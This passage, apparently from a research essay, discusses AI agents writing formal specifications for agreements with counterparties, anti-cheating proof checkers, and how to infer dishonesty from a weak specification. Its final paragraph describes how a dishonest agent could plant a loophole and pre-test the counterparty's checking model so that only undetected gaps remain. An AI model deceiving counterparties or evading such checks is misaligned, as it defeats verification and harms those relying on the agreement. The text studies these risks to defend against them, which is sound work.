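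*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a checker built for submitters who may be trying to cheat. The checker holds its own trusted copy of each statement, and a submission must prove exactly that statement without changing any definition it uses or adding assumptions. The same rules would stop an agent from redefining "locked" or assuming what "custody" does, if the counterparty held the trusted copy. The checker can't verify that the trusted copy is right, so Bloom, who runs the website that collects the Erdős problems, personally reviewed each newly translated statement.

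Human judgement is still needed after the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an earlier AI agent attempted 353 formal statements of Erdős problems and proved or disproved nine, from seven problems. Only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved. In one of the others, the answer depended on which meaning of "density" is used.

### What a counterparty can infer from a weak specification

A weak specification is poor evidence of bad intent. Suppose that 10 agents in 100 (an invented share) are dishonest and always leave out an exit, while the other 90 omit part of the required behaviour 42.5 percent of the time, as Claude did in the study by Ma and colleagues. About 38 honest agents and 10 dishonest ones would then write specifications with an omission. A counterparty that finds an omission should raise its estimate of the probability that the agent is dishonest from 10 to about 21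 percent, so the omission is still more likely to be a mistake.

Honest mistakes are common, so a dishonest agent can plausibly claim that its omission was one. The agent's reaction to a correction may be more informative. An honest agent that forgot about "migrate" can easily delete or declare it. An agent that planned to use it loses something by agreeing, so it has a reason to refuse or to offer another weak rule.

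Agrawal's models looked for programs that a specification allows but its author would reject. A counterparty can use such a program to demand a stronger rule, and an agent can use it to learn what unwanted behavior the specification would allow. Agrawal suggests showing reports of gaps only to the specification's owners and reviewers, but concedes that anyone can search a public specification. A bond's specification has to be visible to the counterparty anyway.

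The agent needs only one gap that the counterparty misses. If it knows which model the counterparty will use, it can run that model beforehand and keep only the omissions the model fails to detect. The counterparty can make this harder by using several models. On the Codeforces problems, the three strongest models together specified 486 of the 581 correctly, compared with about 452 for the best one alone. The counterparty can also insist on the no-exit rule, which catches "migrate" even if no model flags the function.
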